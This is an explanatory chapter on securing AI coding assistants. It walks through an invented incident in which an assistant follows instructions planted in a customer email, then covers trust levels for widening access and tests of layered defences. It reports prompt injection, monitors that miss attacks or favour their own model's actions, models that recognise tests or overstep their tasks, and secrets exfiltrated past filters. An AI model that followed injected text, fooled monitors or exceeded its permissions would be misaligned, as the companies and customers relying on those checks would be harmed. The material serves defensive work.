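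A search like this can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts, or about $300 a transcript. Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. A session that corrects an invoice would cost far less to read, but the investigators also had to worry about whether the AI reading the transcripts was reliable.

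The safest starting point for restoring the repository is the last version from before the first affected session, because deleting only the malicious lines somebody has found leaves any others in place. Releases need to be rebuilt on a clean machine.

The last step is to **warn users**, telling them which versions are affected and what to do. AWS told customers to remove every installation of 1.84.0, including modified copies, and published the file's hash, a fingerprint they could use to recognise it. The earlier steps come first because they stop further harm, but a company should not wait to finish them all before warning users. It can tell them as soon as it knows that a bad version has reached them, and add the details later.

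### An alert from the sales dashboard

The invented company has put a canary key in an old configuration file in the sales dashboard's repository. One afternoon, an assistant tries to use the key.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | The canary raises an alert. The session freezes automatically, and the token service refuses it new tokens |
| 14:09 | The engineer on duty confirms that no test or scanner used the key. She suspends the internal app, which stops assistants in all 12 internal repositories |
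| 14:20 | She revokes the session's tokens and the CI credential for the sales figures, and checks that the old ones fail |
| 14:30 | She stops the dashboard's CI jobs and that evening's release to the sales staff |
| 16:10 | The logs reveal hostile instructions in a customer's email that somebody pasted into an issue. Two earlier sessions had read the same issue, and one of them had pushed a branch |
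| 16:40 | She removes the email and the branch, clears the cache and rebuilds the dashboard from the last version before those sessions |
| 17:00 | She tells the 60 sales staff that no altered version reached them, and turns the app back on |

Internal repositories have about 1,200 sessions a month, or seven per working hour, so the three-hour suspension delays about 20 of them. That delay is acceptable when the alert is probably real. The AI monitor on its own would raise about 12 false alerts a month in this tier. If each led to a three-hour suspension, the assistants there would be unavailable for 36 of roughly 168 working hours, and people would soon suggest switching the monitor off. An alert from the monitor therefore pauses only the session that triggered it until a person or the second check has examined the alert.

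The monitor had read both earlier sessions and flagged neither. In the session where the assistant pushed a branch, it had explained in its reasoning that the customer's email was part of the specification. When the engineer reruns the monitor on the actions alone, the monitor flags that session.

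## Widening access in stages

At 17:00 the engineer restored every permission the assistant had held before the alert. The assistant had just obeyed instructions in a customer's email, but nobody asked whether it should still be able to open pull requests in the internal repositories. The company had no rule for deciding that, either then or when it first gave the assistant a token for all 40 repositories.

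A trust level is a defined set of permissions that the assistant holds until evidence justifies a wider or narrower set. Starting at a low trust level limits what the company can lose while it learns how the assistant behaves.

Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommend something similar in joint guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They suggest first considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. They advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature, as Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, recommends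 tightly bounded pilots. It also advises organisations to decide before deployment who approves the agent's access and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

### Five trust levels

The scheme below turns that advice into permissions a code-hosting service can enforce. It is not an industry standard, and a company should adjust the numbers to its own risks. "Production" here covers the invented company's 12 internal and 3 deploying repositories, because people depend on both kinds.

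| Level | What the assistant may do | Evidence needed to enter | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Read the task's repository and answer the person who asked | An access map; a sandbox that passes its tests; a named person who can stop the assistant | Reading outside its permitted repositories or using a canary token, which ends all access until somebody finds the cause |
| 2. Propose in non-production | Push branches and open pull requests in the 25 non-production repositories | 50 complete session records from level 1 with no attempt to get round a limit | An attempt to get round a limit |
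| 3. Merge in non-production | Merge changes there that pass the checks, except changes to sensitive files | 300 reviewed pull requests with no bad change; adversarial trials | A bad change among its merges |
| 4. Propose in production | Push branches and open pull requests in the 15 production repositories, for people to merge | 300 reviewed merges at level 3 with no bad change; adversarial trials in mirrors of production repositories | A bad change in a pull request, even if the reviewer catches it; a compromised session |
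| 5. Merge in production | Merge one narrow class of production change, such as spelling corrections in help pages | Enough clean changes of that class for the harm a mistake could do; a rehearsed way to undo a merge | A bad merge, or any merge outside the class |

A bad change is one that would do harm or that oversteps the task, such as removing a permission check nobody asked the assistant to touch. Ordinary bugs that a reviewer sends back don't count at levels 2 to 4, because no assistant would advance if they did. They count at level 5, where they reach users before anyone has read the change. In an adversarial trial, a tester plants hostile text or some other trap and watches how the assistant responds.

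The levels are ordered by their worst possible outcome, which is why the assistant can merge by itself at level 3 but needs a person's approval again at level 4. A bad merge in a prototype wastes development work, while a bad pull request in billing could cost customers money if a tired reviewer approves it.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works roughly at level 4. According to GitHub, the agent scans its own code for security faults and leaked secrets and checks new packages against a database of known malware before it finishes a pull request. But it has this level of access from the first day, so a company that wants to grant access only after the agent has proved reliable has to exclude its production repositories at first and add them later.

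Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, asks what level of autonomy each task deserves and what verification would justify it. These are good questions for a developer about to delegate a task. Permissions, however, are more practical to set by repository and file path than by task, because a token can enforce a boundary around a repository but cannot detect where a task ends.

An access level applies to one set-up, meaning a model version with its tools and instructions. The same set-up runs in all 5,000 monthly sessions, so a failure in one is evidence about the rest. This is one reason promotion should be slow and demotion fast. Another is that a mistaken promotion could affect customers, while a mistaken demotion delays some work. The invented company requires two people to approve a promotion, including one from outside the team requesting it. Anyone on duty can demote the assistant,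 and the token service applies the change immediately.

### What 300 clean pull requests prove

Suppose each pull request has the same chance *p* of being bad, independently of the others. The chance that *n* of them are all good is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how high *p* could still be after a clean record, look for the rate at which such a record would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

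Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*.

After 300 pull requests with no bad changes, the true rate of bad changes could be anywhere from zero to 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean pull requests. A single bad change raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of pull requests, so a company would then need about 4,700 in total to get below 0.1%.

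| Repositories | Pull requests a month | Time to 300 (bound of 1%) | Time to 3,000 (bound of 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 1,000 | 9 days | 3 months |
| Non-production | 680 | 13 days | 4½ months |
| Internal | 240 | 5 to 6 weeks | A little over a year |
| Deploying | 80 | Nearly 4 months | Just over 3 years |

The top row is misleading because it treats a change to a prototype as if it revealed as much about billing as a change to billing does. The numbers are also valid only if somebody has examined every pull request. At level 3, colleagues read only 61 of the 612 ordinary pull requests a month, and the other 551 may contain problems that nobody has found. At that pace, reviewing 300 merges would take five months. The company instead has colleagues read every merge for the first 15 days after a promotion to level 3, which takes 50 hours, and then moves to a sample.

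Reviewers also miss some bad changes. If they catch a share *d* of them, the upper bound on the rate of bad changes after *n* apparently clean pull requests becomes 3/(*d* × *n*). If reviewers catch half, the rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 apparently clean pull requests.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in which a model had broken into a real system. It had happened in January, but the company's first scan had overlooked the set of records that contained it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a preliminary scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If a company had given a model wider access in the spring because its record was clean, it would have relied on a record that nobody had properly searched.

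A colleague's approval is also weaker evidence than it looks because the assistant's explanation may sway the reviewer. In a randomised trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code and chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. The favoured option was assigned at random, so shared preferences alone cannot explain the agreement. The questions had more than one reasonable answer, and the trial doesn't show that experts would accept a harmful change. To limit this influence, the company asks a second reader to judge the changed lines without the assistant's summary for pull requests that count towards a promotion.

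### Why a clean record can mislead

Even a perfectly examined record provides little evidence about attacks, because ordinary work contains so few. The company assumed earlier that 50 sessions a month contain hostile text and that one in five of these leads to a pull request. That is 10 in every 1,000 pull requests, or about three in a run of 300. If the assistant resisted all three, the attack success rate could still be as high as 63% by the same calculation.

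Adversarial trials supply the missing attacks. If 300 planted attacks all fail, the bound is again 1%, at least for attackers no better than the testers. The attacks have to differ, since 300 rewordings of one trick provide little more evidence than a single trial. The company also has to decide what counts as failure. The sensible standard is that, with all the defence layers switched on, no planted attack causes more harm than the level is meant to tolerate. A rule that no attack may ever get past the model would keep every assistant at level 1, because persistent attackers still get past the best models.

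Stakes also differ between levels, so the same rate of bad patches can be trivial at one and unacceptable at another. At 1%, the non-production repositories would receive about seven bad patches a month, which somebody would delete. The deploying repositories would receive nearly ten a year, any of which might overcharge customers.

A company can use the 3/*n* bound to decide how many clean changes to require. If it makes *N* changes of some kind each year and can tolerate *k* bad ones, it needs a bound of *k*/*N*, and therefore 3*N*/*k* clean changes. At the present pace, that takes 3/*k* years, whatever the value of *N*. For example, a company that can tolerate one small mistake a month in its help pages needs three clean months. If it can accept a wrong tax calculation only once in ten years, it would need 30 clean years, so people should go on merging those changes.

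Evidence about an assistant's behaviour goes out of date when it gets a new model or tool. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports on *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 runs with four coding products and six models. Changing the model inside one product changed the rate of unrequested actions by up to 15.9 percentage points. Removing one sentence about getting the user's consent raised Claude Code's rate from 0% to 17.1%. A small edit to the instructions could thus cause an assistant that had never overstepped to do so in about one task out of six. The May guidance also warns that models may evolve during deployment or reach a result by a route nobody tested (ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*).

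After any such change, the assistant should re-enter one level lower. Taken literally, this rule would be hard to follow because new models arrive so quickly. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, a new model would usually arrive before the deploying repositories had produced 300 pull requests. A company can shorten the wait by having the new model redo the last 300 completed tasks in mirrored repositories and comparing the results, which takes days. The old version stays in service meanwhile, but the company should replace it soon, because newer models have often been better at resisting attacks and less likely to leave their sandboxes.

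Re-entry works only if somebody notices the change. In August, Anthropic made auto mode, in which an automated reviewer handles the safer approvals, the default for several Claude Code plans (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A customer's assistant could therefore gain more freedom that month without anyone at the customer deciding to grant it. Companies should fix the model version and settings where they can, and treat a changed default as a request for promotion.

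Some models recognise tests, which weakens the adversarial trials in particular. In its March review of an earlier Anthropic report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the possibility that this had affected the results of the model's alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Trials are more convincing if testers plant them among real tasks, in real code, at ordinary times. Good results in both ordinary work and trials are better grounds for promotion than twice as much evidence from either alone, because ordinary work is seldom hostile and trials may look artificial.

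Neither kind of evidence can rule out an assistant that behaves well only until it has wider access. No record from level 3 could settle this, because an assistant at that level has not yet had the opportunity to misuse wider access. The limits at the new level therefore have to keep the damage tolerable if the promotion turns out to be a mistake.

### How access has grown in practice

Few organisations seem to have widened access by counting clean changes. Anthropic says it allowed internal access it had once ruled out because failures had become less likely and it would give up more by not using agents, which had taken on work that once needed a whole team. It responded to the larger blast radius with containment.

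Anthropic did hold back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too large. It expected to release similar models more widely as defenders strengthened critical systems. This is also widening access in stages, but the stages were groups of customers, and the evidence concerned the state of the world's defences as well as the model.

Individual users widen access too. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

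A developer who is watching can reasonably let the assistant run and interrupt it when necessary, but that doesn't support levels 3 and 5, where the assistant merges with nobody there to interrupt. Even if none of the 750 sessions caused serious trouble, the true rate could still be 0.4%, or 20 sessions a month at the invented company.

The longest uninterrupted work steps also nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady across model releases, and people gave the assistant more freedom even while the model stayed the same. Anthropic therefore doubts that better models alone explain the rise and also points to growing trust and more ambitious tasks.

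An outside review gives a reason to be careful with this trust. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of confidence in the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

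Jurkovic and colleagues, who work at METR, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Their judgement concerns catastrophes, and causing one takes far more capability than harming a single company. Even today, a business can't rely much on a model's limited capability to protect it, since the assistant that deleted PocketOS's database needed only a token it had found.

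Limited capability is also a safeguard, but it weakens as models improve. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A model may have a good record partly because it was unable to do certain kinds of harm, and its successor may be able to do them. This is the strongest argument for making new models qualify again for their level of access.

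### What slow expansion costs

Restricting an assistant's access makes it less useful, often to people who did not set the restrictions. Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews at the company that builds the model, so it is weak evidence of the exact gain, but even a small fraction of that gain would be a lot to give up.

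Delaying a model's general release can also hurt its developer. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he believes this probably sacrificed a significant part of a lead of several months. He argues that the delay let many companies secure their systems before such models became widely available.

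Anthropic also holds that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. It opposes rules that would require manual approval of every action, because these create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this position, but the evidence on reviewers' declining attention supports its point about approvals. That evidence supports removing only the approvals that achieve little.

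For the invented company, the cost of delay depends heavily on which promotion it delays:

| Promotion | What it saves each month |
|---|---|
| Level 2 to 3 | 103 hours of routine review in non-production repositories |
| Level 3 to 4 | 640 hours, if the assistant saves a developer two hours on each of 320 production pull requests |
| Level 4 to 5, for help pages | 6 hours, if 12 pull requests a month no longer need a 30-minute review |

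The company should therefore reach level 4 as quickly as the evidence allows, but it need not hurry after that. A new assistant can collect 50 session records in a day or two, 300 reviewed pull requests in 13 days and 300 reviewed merges in another 15. Including the trials, it could reach level 4 in five or six weeks. Level 5 for the help pages would take three clean months and save less than a day's work a month, so the company decides to leave it for later.

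It also applies the demotion rule to the sales dashboard. The hostile email compromised a session at level 4, so the assistant goes back to level 3. The demotion applies to all 15 production repositories, because customers' complaints reach billing's issues in the same way. The assistant can still read production code and answer developers' questions about it, but developers must make any changes themselves.

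Each working day at level 3 takes up about 30 hours of their time. If the company had to design its adversarial trials from scratch, and this took two weeks, the demotion would take up about 300 hours. Spending that much time on an attack that did no lasting harm would tempt managers to waive the rule the next time. If the trials are written in advance and can be run in two days, the demotion takes up about 60 hours.

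## Testing whether the layers work together

If an assistant passes its adversarial trials, the company knows that its defences together were enough to stop those attacks. The trials don't show which layer stopped each attack, or whether an attack that got past one layer would have got past the next one too.

### When miss rates multiply

If three layers miss 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6% of attacks get past all three. Independence means an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Testing each layer separately cannot establish this, because it measures the second layer on all attacks, not only on those the first layer missed.

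Now suppose that a shared weakness disables the first two layers in 5% of attacks. Only the third layer is left to stop those, while the usual rates apply to the other 95%:

0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.006 = 0.0207.

About 2.1% of attacks now get through, more than three times as many as before. Halving the first layer's miss rate would reduce this only to 1.8%, but removing the shared weakness would bring it back to 0.6%.

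Software engineers had reason to doubt that failures are independent long before AI agents existed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran a million tests on each. Most of the programs were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would make similar mistakes in the hard parts of a problem.

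AI judges also tend to miss the same actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several checks on 560 agent actions that a good check should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own. Combined with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Choosing judges from different suppliers helped little.

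A company gains more from adding a different kind of check than from adding a second AI judge, provided the new check works well. In Yang's tests, the rule layer missed 52.9% of harmful actions in cloud and CI tasks, which its rules were not designed for. Adding rules for cloud services cut the layer's own misses by a fifth, but the AI judges already caught everything that the new rules caught. The tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the defences. Someone who knows the rules could write an action that none of them matches.

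### Weaknesses that layers share

**The same model as worker and monitor.** Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier work. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a prompt injection. Showing the action to the monitor in a new conversation avoids this bias, but the worker and monitor may still share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those from the same developer.

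Someone who holds a single administrator credential may be able to remove the branch rules, let CI run without approval and stop the log stream. Companies can give these powers to different people, and send an alert about any change in settings to someone who could not have made it.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed. By default, OpenClaw's main session ran outside a sandbox and could change the agent's configuration file, so an injected instruction could, in theory, switch off its security features one after another.

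Layers can also share a mistaken assumption. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested a proprietary assistant that proposes fixes for GitHub issues. It relied on approval by a developer, a list of permitted commands and the monitoring already in place for other cloud software, and all three failed. The assistant's developers had treated approval of an issue as consent to everything the assistant then did. The monitoring raised no alert because the activity came from a trusted internal service. Approval and monitoring were both based on the assumption that the assistant would act as its user intended.

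Nuclear engineers call it a common-cause failure when redundant components fail for a shared reason, such as poor maintenance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* explains that a successful test of the backup does not rule out a shared cause. Similarly, a monitor that passes its own tests may still fail whenever the assistant does.

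The invented company's billing repository relies on one proxy to filter network traffic, hold the credentials, check each push and log the requests. Anyone who took control of the proxy would defeat these four layers at once.

### 74 attacks on Zero-Trust Agent Cells

*Names Are Not Objects* (Daniel Commey, October 2026) describes a system called Zero-Trust Agent Cells and tests it layer by layer. It assumes that an attacker controls the whole agent, including the model, the software around it and any code it writes, knows the security policy, and can plant files in the project beforehand. The design trusts only the operating system's kernel and sandbox, a program called the broker, the person who writes the policy and the person who reviews requests.

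The agent runs in a cell, a sandbox where it cannot read the project's files, start other programs or use the network, so it has to ask the broker to do these things. The broker first works out which file, program or address the request would really affect, because a harmless-looking name can point to a protected file. Sensitive requests wait for a reviewer, whose approval is valid once and only for that exact object. Any program the broker starts runs in a second sandbox, with rules generated from the same policy. This keeps the two sets of rules consistent, but a file mistakenly left out of the policy may be unprotected in both.

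Commey wrote 74 scripted attacks, ten of which reproduce publicly disclosed incidents. Each attack had a harmless target and a check on the real outcome, such as whether a canary string had reached a test server or a marker file had appeared outside the project. Because scripts carried out the attacks, the results did not depend on whether a model would follow injected instructions.

| Set-up | Succeeded | Held for review | Blocked |
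|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| Tool allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| Broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 49 |
| Full system | 2 | 14 | 58 |

The command sandbox, modelled on those in commercial assistants, confined the programs the agent started but not the agent itself. All ten attacks the agent carried out directly therefore succeeded, as did the eight planted-file attacks mentioned earlier. The broker without the cell also failed to stop the ten direct attacks, because the agent could avoid it.

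The 14 attacks held for review don't clearly count as successes or failures. If the reviewer had approved everything, up to 16 attacks in total could have got through. Yang found that five conclusions changed depending on whether an action sent for review counted as caught, so a company should report such cases separately.

Both attacks that succeeded against the full system sent a secret to an approved address in a form that the filter did not recognise. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) found a similar gap in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. In their two main experiments, a sandbox with no network access prevented all the harm they measured, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one and 12 of 24 in the other. They then added a component that sent approved requests on the agent's behalf. The harmless uploads worked again, but secrets also got out because the component, like Cowork's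 network filter, checked only the destination.

### What removing each defence revealed

Commey then removed defences from the full system and counted how many more attacks succeeded.

| Defence removed | Additional successes |
|---|---|
| A person's approval for sensitive requests | 18 |
| The cell around the agent | 10 |
| File rules in the sandbox for started programs | 7 |
| Checking the real file behind a name | 5 |
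| Checking who sent a request | 3 |
| Strict matching of network addresses | 3 |
| Rejecting repeated requests | 2 |
| Scanning the whole request for secrets | 2 |
| Tying approvals to exact objects | 2 |
| The whole sandbox for started programs | 2 |
| Restrictions on git | 1 |
| The last two together | 5 |
| Safe steps for opening files | 0 |
| The ban on starting further processes | 0 |
| The last two together | 1 |

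The last three rows show why removing one defence at a time can mislead. Removing either defence alone made no difference, but when both were removed, one attack succeeded in all ten repeated trials. Each defence had been backing up the other, so a team that tested only single removals might have concluded that it needed neither.

Removing the whole program sandbox did less harm than removing only its file rules, because the system does not run Python at all without the sandbox. This blocks several attacks but also much ordinary work, and the number of ordinary operations the system completed fell from 43 to 35 out of 46.

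With the full system, the agent completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight approval requests, but only 4 of 7 workflows. The other three needed a virtual environment (a separate set of Python packages), a build that starts other programs, or a git shortcut that the system does not support. With the simple allowlist, the agent completed every operation and workflow. Many projects need builds that start other programs, so the workflow result is the better guide to whether a team could use the system.

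While building the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in his own system. Two let an approval cover something the reviewer had not seen. In four others, a protected file or folder could escape a rule if its name or location changed or if it had a second name. One let a file name alter the sandbox's rules, and one broke an ordinary git command. Commey fixed all eight and added a test for each. Extending the attack suite kept exposing new cases, so 2 out of 74 is not an estimate of how often a stranger's attacks would succeed.

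Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, also found four flaws in testing that had been missed in design review. Attack success fell from 98.3% without defences to 7.7% with all of them. The operating-system sandbox alone accounted for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. The system wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Jing used a model of the sandbox's behaviour for the full set of attacks. Running 66 of them on the real sandbox gave a similar overall rate but often different results for individual attacks.

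The evidence for Zero-Trust Agent Cells comes from its developer, Commey, who tested a Mac-only prototype on one small Python project. Commey has not built a Linux version and expects the sandbox for started programs to be hard to port. The tests used no commercial agent. A simulated reviewer approved every request during ordinary work, so the study does not show how carefully a person would review them.

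### A test plan for an ordinary team

A team can use the same method without building a new system:

1. Copy the repository, its settings and its CI jobs into a separate test organisation. Use fake credentials, and block every outside connection except one to a test server.
2. Choose harmless targets, such as a canary string to send out, a marker branch to create or a fake release credential to use.
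3. Assume that the assistant is hostile. Write scripts that use the tools and permissions of a real session to try to reach each target.
4. Run every attack with all layers off, and repair or discard any that fail even then.
5. Turn every layer on and repeat the attacks. Then switch off one layer at a time, followed by pairs of layers that protect the same thing.
6. Record what each attack reached, whether an alert reached a person and how long it took before the old credential stopped working. Run some ordinary tasks in each set-up too.

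Evidence of whether the layers worked should come from the target, because a defence's log may record a block even though the data left by another route. Some of Singh and Srinivasa's own checks for leaks missed disguised secrets. Logs can also lose records, as in Jing's system, where 9.66% disappeared when two processes wrote to the log at once and 31.32% when eight did.

The team also has to specify what switching off a layer means. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, switched off one stage of a filter against prompt injection. This changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on what the filter did with the inputs that the stage would have judged. They recommend a second test in which the stage keeps running but always gives the same answer. If a monitor can hold back a push, the team should therefore also test a version of it that approves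 everything. If no result changes, either the monitor's verdicts have no effect or other layers already stop all the attacks in the test.

AI layers need repeated tests, because their answers vary. When Jing gave three models the same cases several times, their repeated decisions agreed only 49 to 71% of the time. For hard limits such as token permissions, a few attempts are usually enough.

### The test table for billing

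The invented company writes 24 attacks for a copy of its billing repository, six for each of four goals: sending marked code to the test server, changing a copy of the website repository, using a fake release credential, and proposing a plausible but wrong tax rule. All 24 succeed with every layer off.

Reviewers know that tests are under way but not which changes are part of the tests. They see each change only once, because they might recognise it the second time, so the team reuses their verdicts. The team measures revocation times from when an attack first reaches its target.

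| Layer switched off | Code sent out | Website changed | Release credential used | Wrong tax rule merged | Alert about a success | Minutes to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None | No credential misused |
| Sandbox network rules | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | After 22 minutes | 41 |
| Narrow token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None | No credential misused |
| Proxy's GitHub rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None | No credential misused |
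| Narrow token and proxy's GitHub rules | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Within 1 minute | 14 |
| Approval of CI runs | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | None | 95 |
| Monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | None | No credential misused |
| Colleague's approval of the merge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | None | No credential misused |

The narrow token and the proxy's GitHub rules back each other up, so the website is safe unless both are off. The monitor misses three of the six wrong tax rules and the colleagues who review the changes miss two, but only one gets past both. That is the number we would expect if the monitor and the reviewers failed independently (1/2 × 1/3 × 6), although six attacks are far too few to prove that they do.

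In another run, the tester takes control of the proxy. All six attempts to send out code succeed, and the tester can delete the records of them from the proxy's log. The tester still cannot merge a change alone or start CI without approval, because GitHub enforces those rules. The company adds a separate firewall with its own log, managed by a different administrator.

If we count only successful attacks, the network rules matter more than the approval of CI runs. But the stolen code would mainly harm the company, while an attacker with the real release credential could change what every customer pays. No alert goes off when the credential is used, so the tester has to tell the engineer on duty after an hour. The engineer then spends 35 minutes finding somebody with permission to revoke it.

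The most important missing layer is a separate cache for the release job. The company had known about the shared cache since it drew up its access map, but separating it seemed less urgent once CI runs needed approval. The release credential therefore depended on the monitor, which stopped two of the six attacks, and on the person who approves CI runs. This person refused all six, but someone who misses as many as 39% of such attacks would still have a 5% chance of refusing all six.

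The company separates the caches and repeats the six attacks without requiring approval for CI runs. None of them reaches the release credential. The company also adds an alert for any use of the credential outside the release job and lets the engineer on duty revoke the credential. In a final drill, the tester uses the fake credential directly. The alert arrives within a minute, and the credential stops working after 11 minutes.
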